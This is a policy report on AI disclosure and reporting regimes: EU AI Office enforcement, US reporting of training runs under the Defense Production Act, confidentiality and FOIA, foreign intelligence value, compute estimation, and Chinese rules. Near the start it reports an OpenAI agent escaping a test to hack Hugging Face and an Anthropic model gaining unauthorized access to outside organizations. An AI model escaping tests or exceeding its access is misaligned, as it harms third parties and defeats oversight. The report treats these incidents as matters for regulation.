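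The AI Office's main powers are to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global turnover. For a company with revenues of $500 million, that is $15 million, or 15 times California's maximum for a single violation. However, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people to check the claims of companies with thousands of staff.

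The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The AI Office had more questions after two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, describes requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The requests suggest that it is willing to use its powers against American companies, but Constantin's *‘AI must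 remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the act covers these incidents. One possible difficulty is that the act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The Commission was still asking both companies for details in November, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to develop the ability to check claims about training compute and test results.

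## Federal reporting of large training runs

The US government once required developers to report much of what the EU's AI Office now asks them for. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to file nonpublic reports on their largest training runs with the Department of Commerce. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rules for regular reporting. The statute that the order relied on remains, and a later president could use it again.

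### What developers had to report

The order, which appeared in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, covered companies that were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large, broadly trained models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company had to report on three subjects:

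- training under way or planned, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

The third item included tests of whether a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A developer whose model broke into a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts would therefore have had to report that specific result, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a summary. A confidential report can also include details about the security of the model's weights that would help a thief if they appeared in a public safety framework.

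Until Commerce set other conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because a specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order set the threshold at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data center with fast internal networking. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The government could thus learn who was able to train a very large model, as well as who was planning to.

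Kolt and colleagues pointed out that the order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, began with a mandatory survey of developers on January 26, 2024.

### The power to demand reports

A president needs a statute to require reports of large training runs. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the government ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect property and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

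Anyone who willfully refuses to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously. Section 705 does not let the government delay or forbid a model's release, even if the report is alarming.

The legal dispute is about the connection to defense. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, noted that the order relies on a Cold War-era law for AI testing and reporting requirements. The bureau argued in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need dual-use models to remain competitive. It said the government therefore has to know who can build these models, whether the models are reliable, how well companies protect them, and what weapons an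 adversary could develop with them.

This argument is convincing for models that the armed forces might buy and for tests related to weapons or hacking. It would be a weaker basis for asking about every kind of harm a commercial chatbot might cause. In 2015, when the bureau wrote its general rules for industry surveys, a member of the public raised a broader objection that the act was arguably outdated and gave the president a lot of power over the economy. The bureau replied that this was a matter for Congress.

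### What section 705(d) keeps confidential

Section 705(d) makes a report confidential if the government deems it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. The company does not have to give a reason. In practice it does not have to ask, because the Bureau of Industry and Security deems every response confidential under its survey rules.

Nobody may then publish or disclose the report unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The president has delegated this decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who has passed it to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, as the bureau explained in the Federal Register (2015).

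To release information, the Under Secretary must find that keeping it secret harms the national defense, which is almost the reverse of the finding required to classify it. The Under Secretary might be able to release the seven-out-of-ten result to warn hospitals and power companies, because the act counts homeland security as part of national defense. Releasing evidence that a developer had exaggerated the quality of its safeguards would be harder to justify, even if its customers badly needed to know.

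An official who willfully leaks a report faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to file one, which is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The penalty applies to "any person" except someone who was only careless.

The clause does not specify whether giving a report to Congress counts as disclosure. A 1953 provision expressly let Congress and the Department of Justice see price control records, but Congress repealed it in 1992, and section 705(d) has no similar exception. The clause would obstruct the proposal by Kolt and colleagues to share information about risks with other developers and independent experts, because the bureau could not pass on a confidential report without the Under Secretary's finding.

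Confidential reports under section 705 are not classified. The confidentiality clause restricts information that the government has obtained, so a developer should still be free to publish its own copy of a report.

### Whether FOIA could open the reports

In a notice about a survey of the space industry, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that responses were exempt from FOIA requests, but this may overstate how certain the exemption is. Commerce cited section 705(d) four times in fiscal year 2025 to withhold records under Exemption 3, which protects material that other statutes keep secret. However, the Department of Justice table that records these citations, *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*, does not mark the clause as one that a court has accepted. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the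 FOIA* (2026) also omits the clause but includes the same act's protection for filings on foreign investment.

In 1978, a federal appeals court rejected the use of a very similar clause to withhold records. The American Jewish Congress had asked the Commerce Department for reports from exporters that had received requests from foreign countries to support boycotts of other countries. The department refused, citing a clause in the Export Administration Act that protected any information that officials deemed confidential or that a company asked to keep confidential. Officials could release such information only if withholding it was contrary to the "national interest".

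In *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* (1978), Judge Robinson wrote that this clause did not qualify under Exemption 3 because it gave officials discretion over release, covered everything they collected under the act rather than particular types of information, and set too vague a standard.

Section 705(d) has the same structure, so the court's reasoning probably applies to it, although the court did not rule on it. The government could argue that "national defense" is more precise than "national interest", and the court approved of an Atomic Energy Act test based on risk to the "common defense and security". But that test covers the danger of releasing information, while section 705(d) provides a standard only for the danger of keeping it secret.

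Developers would still have considerable protection. The court left open whether other exemptions applied, and Exemption 4 should cover unpublished test results. The location of a computing cluster may be harder to protect if the company has announced it or people nearby can see the site. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by naming AI reports in a new secrecy provision that cites FOIA. Courts have accepted a more specific provision for export license applications.

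### The proposal for quarterly reports

In September 2024 the bureau proposed replacing its one-time survey with regular reporting. The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, and to anyone else in the United States. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

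A developer planning a training run above 10^26 operations would have followed these steps:

1. It notifies the bureau by email on the next quarterly date: January 15, April 15, July 15 or October 15. Each notice covers plans for the following six months.
2. The bureau sends detailed questions, and the developer answers within 30 days.
3. The developer has 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.
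4. It keeps filing every quarter until it has confirmed seven times in a row that it has nothing to report.

The questions would have covered the subjects in Biden's order, plus any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The bureau planned a separate survey for biological models.

The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. The proposed rule gave an email address for the first notice but set no standard for storing the answers. Anyone who stole a full set of answers would have learned where the largest clusters were, what each developer planned for the next six months and how it guarded its weights. Section 705(d) might discourage an official from leaking this information, but its $10,000 fine is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

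Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, wanted the bureau to collect more. Its comment made five recommendations, none of which concerned storage or legal authority:

- a protected or anonymous way for developers' employees to report concerns;
- quarterly interviews with employees;
- forecasts of when models would gain dangerous abilities;
- a short summary that non-experts could understand;
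- notice within five days of any major improvement that posed an imminent security risk.

The first recommendation would have limited companies' secrecy by requiring developers to confirm that their nondisclosure agreements did not stop employees from contacting the bureau. The bureau's survey rules already override such agreements, but only for those who receive a survey. Palisade's version would have let employees volunteer information the bureau had not requested. The last recommendation would have closed a gap in the quarterly schedule, under which a developer that discovered a dangerous ability in late April might have waited until July to report it.

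### After the revocation

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This immediately ended the duty to share safety test results, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) later that month, directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind earlier actions that conflicted with American dominance in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not finalize its rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which a tracker of federal regulations still listed as a proposal in early 2026.

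The revocation did not change section 705, so the answers to the January 2024 survey should still be confidential. It is less clear whether they would stay confidential if Congress let the Defense Production Act expire. The power to demand information would last another two years, but the section does not say how long the confidentiality lasts. The court in the boycott case noticed a similar problem with the export law but did not resolve it.

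Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on voluntary testing instead of mandatory reports. De Mooy (2026) observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the government could force developers to take part only by invoking the Defense Production Act.

De Mooy also describes two bills that would give federal reporting a new legal basis. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would restore the 10^26-operation threshold and require transparency, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Such legislation would not need to present AI safety as a defense production issue, and it could specify what Congress may see.

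### Compute as a trigger for reporting

Because developers can estimate training compute in advance, the bureau could propose six months' notice of a training run. Publishing a threshold also does not reveal how the government tests models. De Mooy compares this approach to export controls on encryption, which gave companies public limits on key length while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

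The Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal's online publication, notes that compute leaves out other factors, such as the quality of the training data. As methods improve, developers also need less compute to reach the same level of ability. If the amount fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but its developer would no longer have to report it.

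In September 2024 the bureau believed the threshold was higher than the training compute of all or nearly all models in use, so it would mainly cover the next generation. By 2026, most of Anthropic's new models were below the threshold.

Developers might also have stayed below the threshold by splitting their training into separate runs. The proposed rule counted reinforcement learning as training, but it applied the threshold to a "training run" and did not specify whether successive runs on the same model should be added together. A developer could have used 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, then argued that neither run was large enough to report. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting operations cumulatively.

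Biden's order let Commerce update the reporting threshold without action by Congress. Lowering it to 10^25 operations, as in the EU, would have covered more of the efficient models but also many weaker ones, leaving the bureau with more reports to read and more secrets to protect.

The duty to report clusters would have helped, because a developer of efficient models may still own a very large cluster. Once a company reported acquiring one, the bureau could have asked about its work on dual-use models, which the proposed rule defined by their size and abilities rather than their training compute. But the bureau had said it intended the requirements to cover only models above the threshold, so a company might have refused to discuss models below it. A developer that rented its computing power might not have had to report a cluster.

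De Mooy recommends keeping a threshold as an initial screen and combining it with tests for dangerous abilities and checks on later changes to a model. One way to do this would be to require any developer that has ever crossed the compute threshold to report test results showing dangerous abilities in any of its models, however little compute the model took to train. This would cover an established company's efficient models, but not those of a newcomer that reached the frontier without ever crossing the threshold.

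## What a foreign intelligence service can learn from disclosures

Business groups that opposed SB 53 warned that foreign adversaries would want the reports it requires, and the Bureau of Industry and Security called the answers to its planned survey "extremely sensitive". These worries are reasonable, but they apply much more to some kinds of information than to others, because a foreign intelligence service gains little from a fact it already has or cannot use.

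### Putting a value on one piece of information

The marginal intelligence value of a disclosure is what it adds to what a foreign service already knows or could cheaply find out. It depends on three factors:

marginal intelligence value = usefulness × chance that the service does not already know × ability to act on it

RAND researchers asked similar questions about public maps after September 2001. Usefulness can range from 0 to 10, and the other two factors from 0 to 1.

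The model described earlier broke into a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts. Once the model is on sale, a foreign service can buy access and run a similar test, so the success rate might score 2 for usefulness, 0.2 for novelty and 0.5 for the ability to act, which multiply to 0.2. The exact wording that defeats the safeguard might score 8, 0.7 and 0.9, or about 5. These scores are invented, but the wording would score much higher than the success rate under most plausible choices.

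The factors multiply, so a disclosure is nearly harmless if any one of them is very low. For example, a government gains little from an excellent training recipe if it lacks the chips to use it.

Novelty is the hardest factor to judge, since a developer rarely knows what a foreign service has already collected. It is also a matter of degree, because a service may hold an estimate it doesn't trust or a stolen file that could have been planted. A document that a company publishes under threat of penalties for false statements can show whether that information is accurate, so it has some value to the service even if it contains nothing new.

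### When secrecy protects and when it doesn't

The formula leaves out defenders, whom a disclosure can also help. Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, compares two conflicting slogans in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Computer security experts say there is "no security through obscurity", while the military says that "loose lips sink ships". Swire argues that each slogan is right under certain conditions, which depend on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

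| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Publication does no harm (a model's supported languages) | Publish (general facts about a model's risks) |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Keep secret (the alarm layout around model weights) | Share with selected defenders (an unrepaired weakness in common software) |

The AI examples are additions to Swire's scheme. Swire judges how much secrecy helps by how well a hidden defense stops the first attack, how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each one and share with one another, and how easily the defender can change the defense. Swire rates these factors as high or low without assigning numbers, as *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) noted.

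Users make an enormous number of attempts to bypass the safeguards on a public chatbot. They see the result of each attempt immediately and share what they learn online, so how the safeguards work will not stay secret for long. The systems that guard unreleased weights face fewer serious attempts, and an intruder who fails may learn little. A developer can therefore have good reasons to be fairly open about its chatbot safeguards and secretive about how it protects unreleased weights.

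Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire's paper treated disclosure as all or nothing, although advocates of disclosure don't want to publish every detail. This objection still matters, and legislators can meet it by judging documents passage by passage, as redaction clauses allow.

Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's conclusion that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. Aitel argued that people may not notice when someone hacks their computer, as they would if someone stole their chair. For AI developers, this affects the novelty factor because a company that hasn't detected a theft will overestimate how many of its secrets are still secret.

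### Harmless pieces and the mosaic effect

A reviewer who judges each passage separately can miss the mosaic effect, in which details that are harmless alone become useful to an adversary when combined. For example, a developer might announce when a training run will end, a building permit might show where the chips are, and a job advertisement might name the contractor that maintains the cooling system. A saboteur who read all three would know where to attack, by what date, and which contractor might offer a way in.

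US agencies have used the mosaic theory to resist FOIA requests, and more often since the attacks of September 2001, according to Just Security. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, accepts that the theory is essentially valid but criticizes how agencies apply it. He argues that their claims are unfalsifiable, hard to reconcile with FOIA's text and purpose, and open to abuse. An agency can say that a seemingly unimportant record might reveal something to a foreign analyst when combined with other records, without saying what it would reveal or what the other records are. Since an agency could say this of any record, the argument has no natural limit. Pozen wants judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, likewise finds the theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world but observes that people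 usually offer it as an argument.

One remedy would be to require anyone who invokes the mosaic effect to state which other items a foreign service would need, how easily it could get them, and what it could infer from the combination. A developer could record this with the unredacted copy that SB 53 already requires it to keep.

### Estimating training compute from public sources

Training compute is a good test of the mosaic effect, because anyone can work through the inference. An analyst multiplies the number of chips by each chip's speed, the share of that speed the developer actually achieves, and the length of the training run in seconds. For 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of capacity for 90 days:

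100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

This is about three times the threshold in SB 53. The four inputs are not equally easy to find.

The number of chips is the one that outsiders have worked on most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates it for large data centers:

1. It finds a site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images. AI data centers stand out because of their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations.
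2. It counts the cooling units and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and infers the power of the computers inside.
3. It compares the result with permits. Diesel generators need air quality permits, which often list their number and capacity, and the applications may include blueprints.
4. It divides the power by what each chip needs, including the servers and networking around it.

If each chip draws 700 watts and the other equipment adds 74 percent to that, a figure Epoch AI uses for some servers, 100,000 chips need about 122 megawatts.

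The method estimates power well. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing equipment's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the example, that error alone would give a range of roughly 71,000 to 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but a government with its own satellites could probably do better. It might also buy outside analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a model that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells to companies.

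The manufacturer's data sheet lists a chip's speed, but the speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and half as many with 16-bit numbers. An analyst who guesses the wrong one of these formats will get the chip's speed wrong by a factor of two.

An outside observer cannot see what share of a data center's capacity a training run uses or how long the run lasts. Satellite images can show that a building is operating, but not whether it is training a model, or which one. Even the user may be unclear. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the site's "speculative" user. Cloud companies also rent chips to AI developers under secret terms, and the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't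 use most AI compute*.

Securities filings fill some of these gaps. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe its finances. Anthropic did so in October 2026, reporting compute costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) adds that the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started by June 30. A foreign analyst can use such figures to forecast a developer's capacity years ahead.

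A developer's business partners can also reveal its plans. Before Anthropic's filing became public, a SpaceX filing disclosed Anthropic's reported contract to buy $1.25 billion of compute a month from xAI, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

However, a foreign intelligence service can infer little about any one model from spending. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, half of Anthropic's $8.9 billion would buy about 3.2 × 10^27 operations on the chips in the example. That is enough for 32 training runs of 10^26 operations each, or for a few larger runs and thousands of experiments.

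### How the estimates compared with Anthropic's own figures

*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic said it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. It also reports that Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimated the compute used.

One of those outsiders, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 operations, the same total as in the example. In a comment on the post by backslashN, Nesov suggested possible reasons the guess was wrong. Anthropic might have trained with 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers, used a smaller model and less text relative to its size, and used its chips less efficiently than Nesov had assumed. Nesov's revised guess was about half as much chip time. Nesov still thinks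 Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 operations, which is compatible with a statement about "most" models.

This is only a partial test of the satellite method, because Nesov relied partly on prices and likely profit margins. But the suspected errors all concern things that a satellite could not have seen either. In the example, if the developer had used a third of the chips for 30 days instead of all of them for 90, the total would fall from 3 × 10^26 to about 3.5 × 10^25, but the building would look the same. Public sources therefore provide good evidence of what a developer could train, but much weaker evidence of what it did train.

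Anthropic's statement was thus news to outsiders and perhaps to foreign services, which could also find it useful. A government that cannot buy enough advanced chips learns that better algorithms can partly make up for the shortage, and may shift money into research. But Anthropic gave a ceiling rather than exact totals, and did not explain how it saved the compute. A total also does not show how a developer divided its training between pretraining and teaching the model to reason, and Epoch AI argues that the latter can add far more ability per operation. McCandlish accepted that the disclosure, which no disclosure law had required, weakened Anthropic's competitive position, but thought the public's need for the information mattered more.

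### What six kinds of information are worth

Neither the three state laws nor the EU rules require developers to publish in full the items most valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The table compares what the laws and rules require with what a foreign service would gain from full disclosure.

| Information | What the laws make public | What only officials receive | Value to a foreign service if published in full |
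|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | No figure | EU: the figure, on request | Moderate |
| Capability scores | Summaries of risk assessments | EU: detailed results | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones |
| Training methods | EU: a summary of training content | EU: methods and main design choices | High |
| Security measures for weights | General descriptions in safety frameworks | EU: the full framework and security measures | Low for principles, high for details |
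| Unpatched weaknesses | No specific duty | EU: possibly, in test samples | High until repaired |
| Incident reports | California: anonymized annual summary from 2027 | States and EU: individual reports | Varies, high if they reveal what the victim detected |

Of the information developers disclose, capability scores for released models are the easiest for a foreign intelligence service to get elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, and that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, leads the open models. A foreign government can track this gap without seeing any developer's files.

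Unreleased models differ from released ones because outsiders cannot test them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a pretraining loss curve that included an unreleased model. Anthropic published its own curve two weeks later. 机器之心 wrote that leading laboratories had long treated such curves as their most sensitive information. Both companies released them voluntarily. The nearest compulsory documents are the confidential internal-use summaries for state officials.

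Training methods score highly on all three factors for any country with enough chips and skilled engineers. Some of the evidence Anthropic removed from its October assessment was so sensitive that METR found it hard even to describe what was missing. Publishing this kind of detail would help rivals, as critics say, but SB 53 and its successors don't require it. The risk is greater at the AI Office in Brussels, which can collect training methods from many developers. Storing that information more securely would reduce the risk, but narrowing the public reports would not.

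The risk is harder to judge for security measures, since SB 53 requires developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased weights. A spy who reads that two employees must approve every transfer of weights learns what to expect, but a competent service would probably have guessed it. A network diagram or a list of security products would be far more useful, and the developer can leave these out. A vague description can also hide poor security, which the developer has reason to conceal from customers as well as spies.

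A foreign intelligence service can use an unpatched weakness in a model only until it is fixed. The developer may be able to fix it within days, so even a brief period of secrecy can prevent most of the harm. Publishing the weakness afterwards helps other developers check their own models, but it could also expose models that share the weakness and haven't yet been fixed.

An incident report can help the intelligence service that caused the incident. If spies copied model weights and the developer announced what it had detected, the spies would know which of their methods to replace. Anonymizing reports reduces this problem but may not remove it, because there are so few frontier developers that a reader might identify the company by combining a mention of an unusual incident with press coverage.

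### Theft, recruitment, open research and distillation

A foreign intelligence service has other ways to learn all of this. The easier it is to learn something in one of those ways, the less a public document adds.

A foreign intelligence service can steal complete files instead of relying on the summaries in disclosures. In October 2026, *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that friendly hackers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging system its staff use for much of their work, through weaknesses in other companies' products. A hostile service with the same access might have read discussions that no disclosure law would make public.

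An intelligence service can learn even more by recruiting an employee, who can explain why an experiment failed and answer further questions. Rival companies can legally obtain some of the same knowledge by hiring that person. Redacting a public report does not prevent either the recruitment or the hiring.

Open research is free and often detailed, and any government can read it. The US advisory on Chinese AI companies discussed below cites the training cost of $5.6 million given in a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The American agencies call that figure misleading.

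Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, needs only access to the stronger model. In September 2026 NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on a huge scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The three agencies say the companies:

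- extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024;
- used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions;
- bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers;
- switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked them.

According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and saves them time and money. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

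The advisory is detailed about the models involved but less convincing about some dates. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not publicly available until August and September 2025. This makes the account of DeepSeek's earlier models harder to rely on, though it doesn't disprove the wider accusation.

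The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation itself a useful research technique, but they object to the scale of these campaigns and to their evasion of American companies' terms of use.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, makes disclosures about what a released model can do less valuable, since a company that has collected millions of the model's answers already knows a lot about its abilities. Disclosures about training methods lose much less value, because the answers don't show the company how the original developer produced them. No one can distill an unreleased model without first gaining access to it.

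### Whether a foreign service has used a mandated disclosure

There seems to be no public case of a foreign intelligence service using a document that an AI disclosure law required. The closest examples involve material that companies published voluntarily. Chinese news outlets analyzed Anthropic's December figures within a day, and American agencies used DeepSeek's technical report.

The absence of a known case in which a foreign intelligence service used these disclosures is weak evidence that the laws are safe. An intelligence officer who reads a safety framework online looks like any other visitor to the website, and the service has no reason to announce what it learned. The state laws are also new, and only California's is in force so far.

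Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that foreign services had gained something important from these documents, and a 5 percent chance that such a gain would have become public by now. The lack of a public case should lower their estimate only to about 49 percent. It doesn't support critics either, because there would also be no public case if the documents had been useless. US counterintelligence agencies may have better evidence of what foreign services collect, but publishing it could reveal how they obtained it.

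## Unequal openness between democracies and authoritarian states

Even if no single document gives much away, disclosure laws could put democracies at a disadvantage when their rivals publish nothing in return. This argument has three premises:

1. Democracies make AI developers publish information.
2. Authoritarian rivals do not.
3. Each side reads what the other publishes and can use it.

If all three hold, disclosure laws move knowledge only from democracies to authoritarian states. China matters most because its developers are the closest competitors to American developers.

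Democracies do require AI developers to publish information, though not weights or detailed training methods. Both sides also read each other's material. Chinese media covered Anthropic's training figures, and Americans used DeepSeek's technical report. The claim about authoritarian states is harder to assess because China requires extensive disclosure, but mostly to the state.

### What Chinese developers file with the state

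China's rules on algorithms took effect in March 2022 and cover services that generate, rank, filter or personalize content. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation from Stanford University, sets out the filing process. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilize people must file within 10 working days of launch. It submits its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use, a self-assessment report and the text it plans to publish. If the filing is complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a number and publish the registration.

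Anyone can look up these filings on a government website, according to China Justice Observer, but the form lists the self-assessment separately from the text for publication, so the public presumably sees only that text. Providers must also explain the basic principles and main mechanisms of their algorithms. DeepSeek has published such an explanation, which covers how it trains its models.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) added rules for chatbots and similar services. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing. Inspectors can make the provider explain where its training data came from and how it labeled the data, but they must keep state and commercial secrets confidential. As in the EU, officials see much more than the public does.

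The Chinese measures have a different purpose, though. They require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and a provider that discovers illegal content, such as a chatbot's call to overthrow the government, must stop it and report it to the authorities. The measures exempt models that a developer has not offered to the public, so they would not require a report about an unreleased model that broke into a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts. California's confidential internal-use summaries could cover such a model. Chinese officials can still ask about unreleased models informally and apparently do, since Reuters reported that they discussed such models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in 2026.

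### Two days to report a software flaw

Since September 2021, China's most demanding disclosure rule has required companies that make software or hardware to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains that researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the manufacturer has dealt with it, and that they may not give undisclosed details to anyone overseas except the manufacturer. *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (Schneier, 2021) points out that this exception still lets Chinese researchers warn a foreign company about its own product.

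Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced what happens to a report after a company submits it:

1. The ministry shares it with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency team.
2. The emergency team runs a database that gives partner organizations access to the report.
3. Those partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign espionage, and a known contractor of the Chinese military.

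In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this to making American companies report flaws to CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and then telling the CIA and the NSA to partner with CISA on the database. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, similarly states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. There is less evidence about the effect of the 2021 rule itself. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rule began and thought the rule was a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

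The two-day deadline still applies, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether the wording that defeats an AI model's safeguard counts as a flaw in a "network product". But suppose the model in the example, while attacking the simulated network, found an unknown flaw in real software that its developer also sells. A developer in China would have to report the flaw within two days, and state hackers might use it before anyone repaired it. Chinese intelligence could learn of many more flaws through this rule as models get better at finding them.

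The rule also covers foreign companies that do business in China, so it can give the Chinese government the kind of detail that American disclosure laws let developers withhold.

### Newer rules on frontier risk

China's recent work on frontier AI has produced more guidance and plans than public reports. The internet regulator published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, extending it to AI agents and open-source models, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). In July, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that authorities were also building a safety benchmark for AI models. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) describes planned standards on the loss of human control but gives no date for them. Enforcement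 has meanwhile focused on matters such as labels for AI-generated content, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

China does not appear to have an equivalent of SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework, so the premise about authoritarian states is mostly right as a description of the law on catastrophic risk.

### What developers publish by choice

Chinese developers have nevertheless published a lot that no law required. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot let anyone download their models' weights, and DeepSeek has described its methods in technical reports. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American AI companies keep even their trailing models closed, while China "apparently shares its best with everyone". This slightly overstates the contrast, since some American companies do release weights, but it is fair for the leading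 closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

American developers publish less than they used to, and no disclosure law has reversed this. Google described the design behind today's language models in a public 2017 paper. OpenAI gave the size of GPT-3 in 2020, but in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it withheld the model's size, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety.

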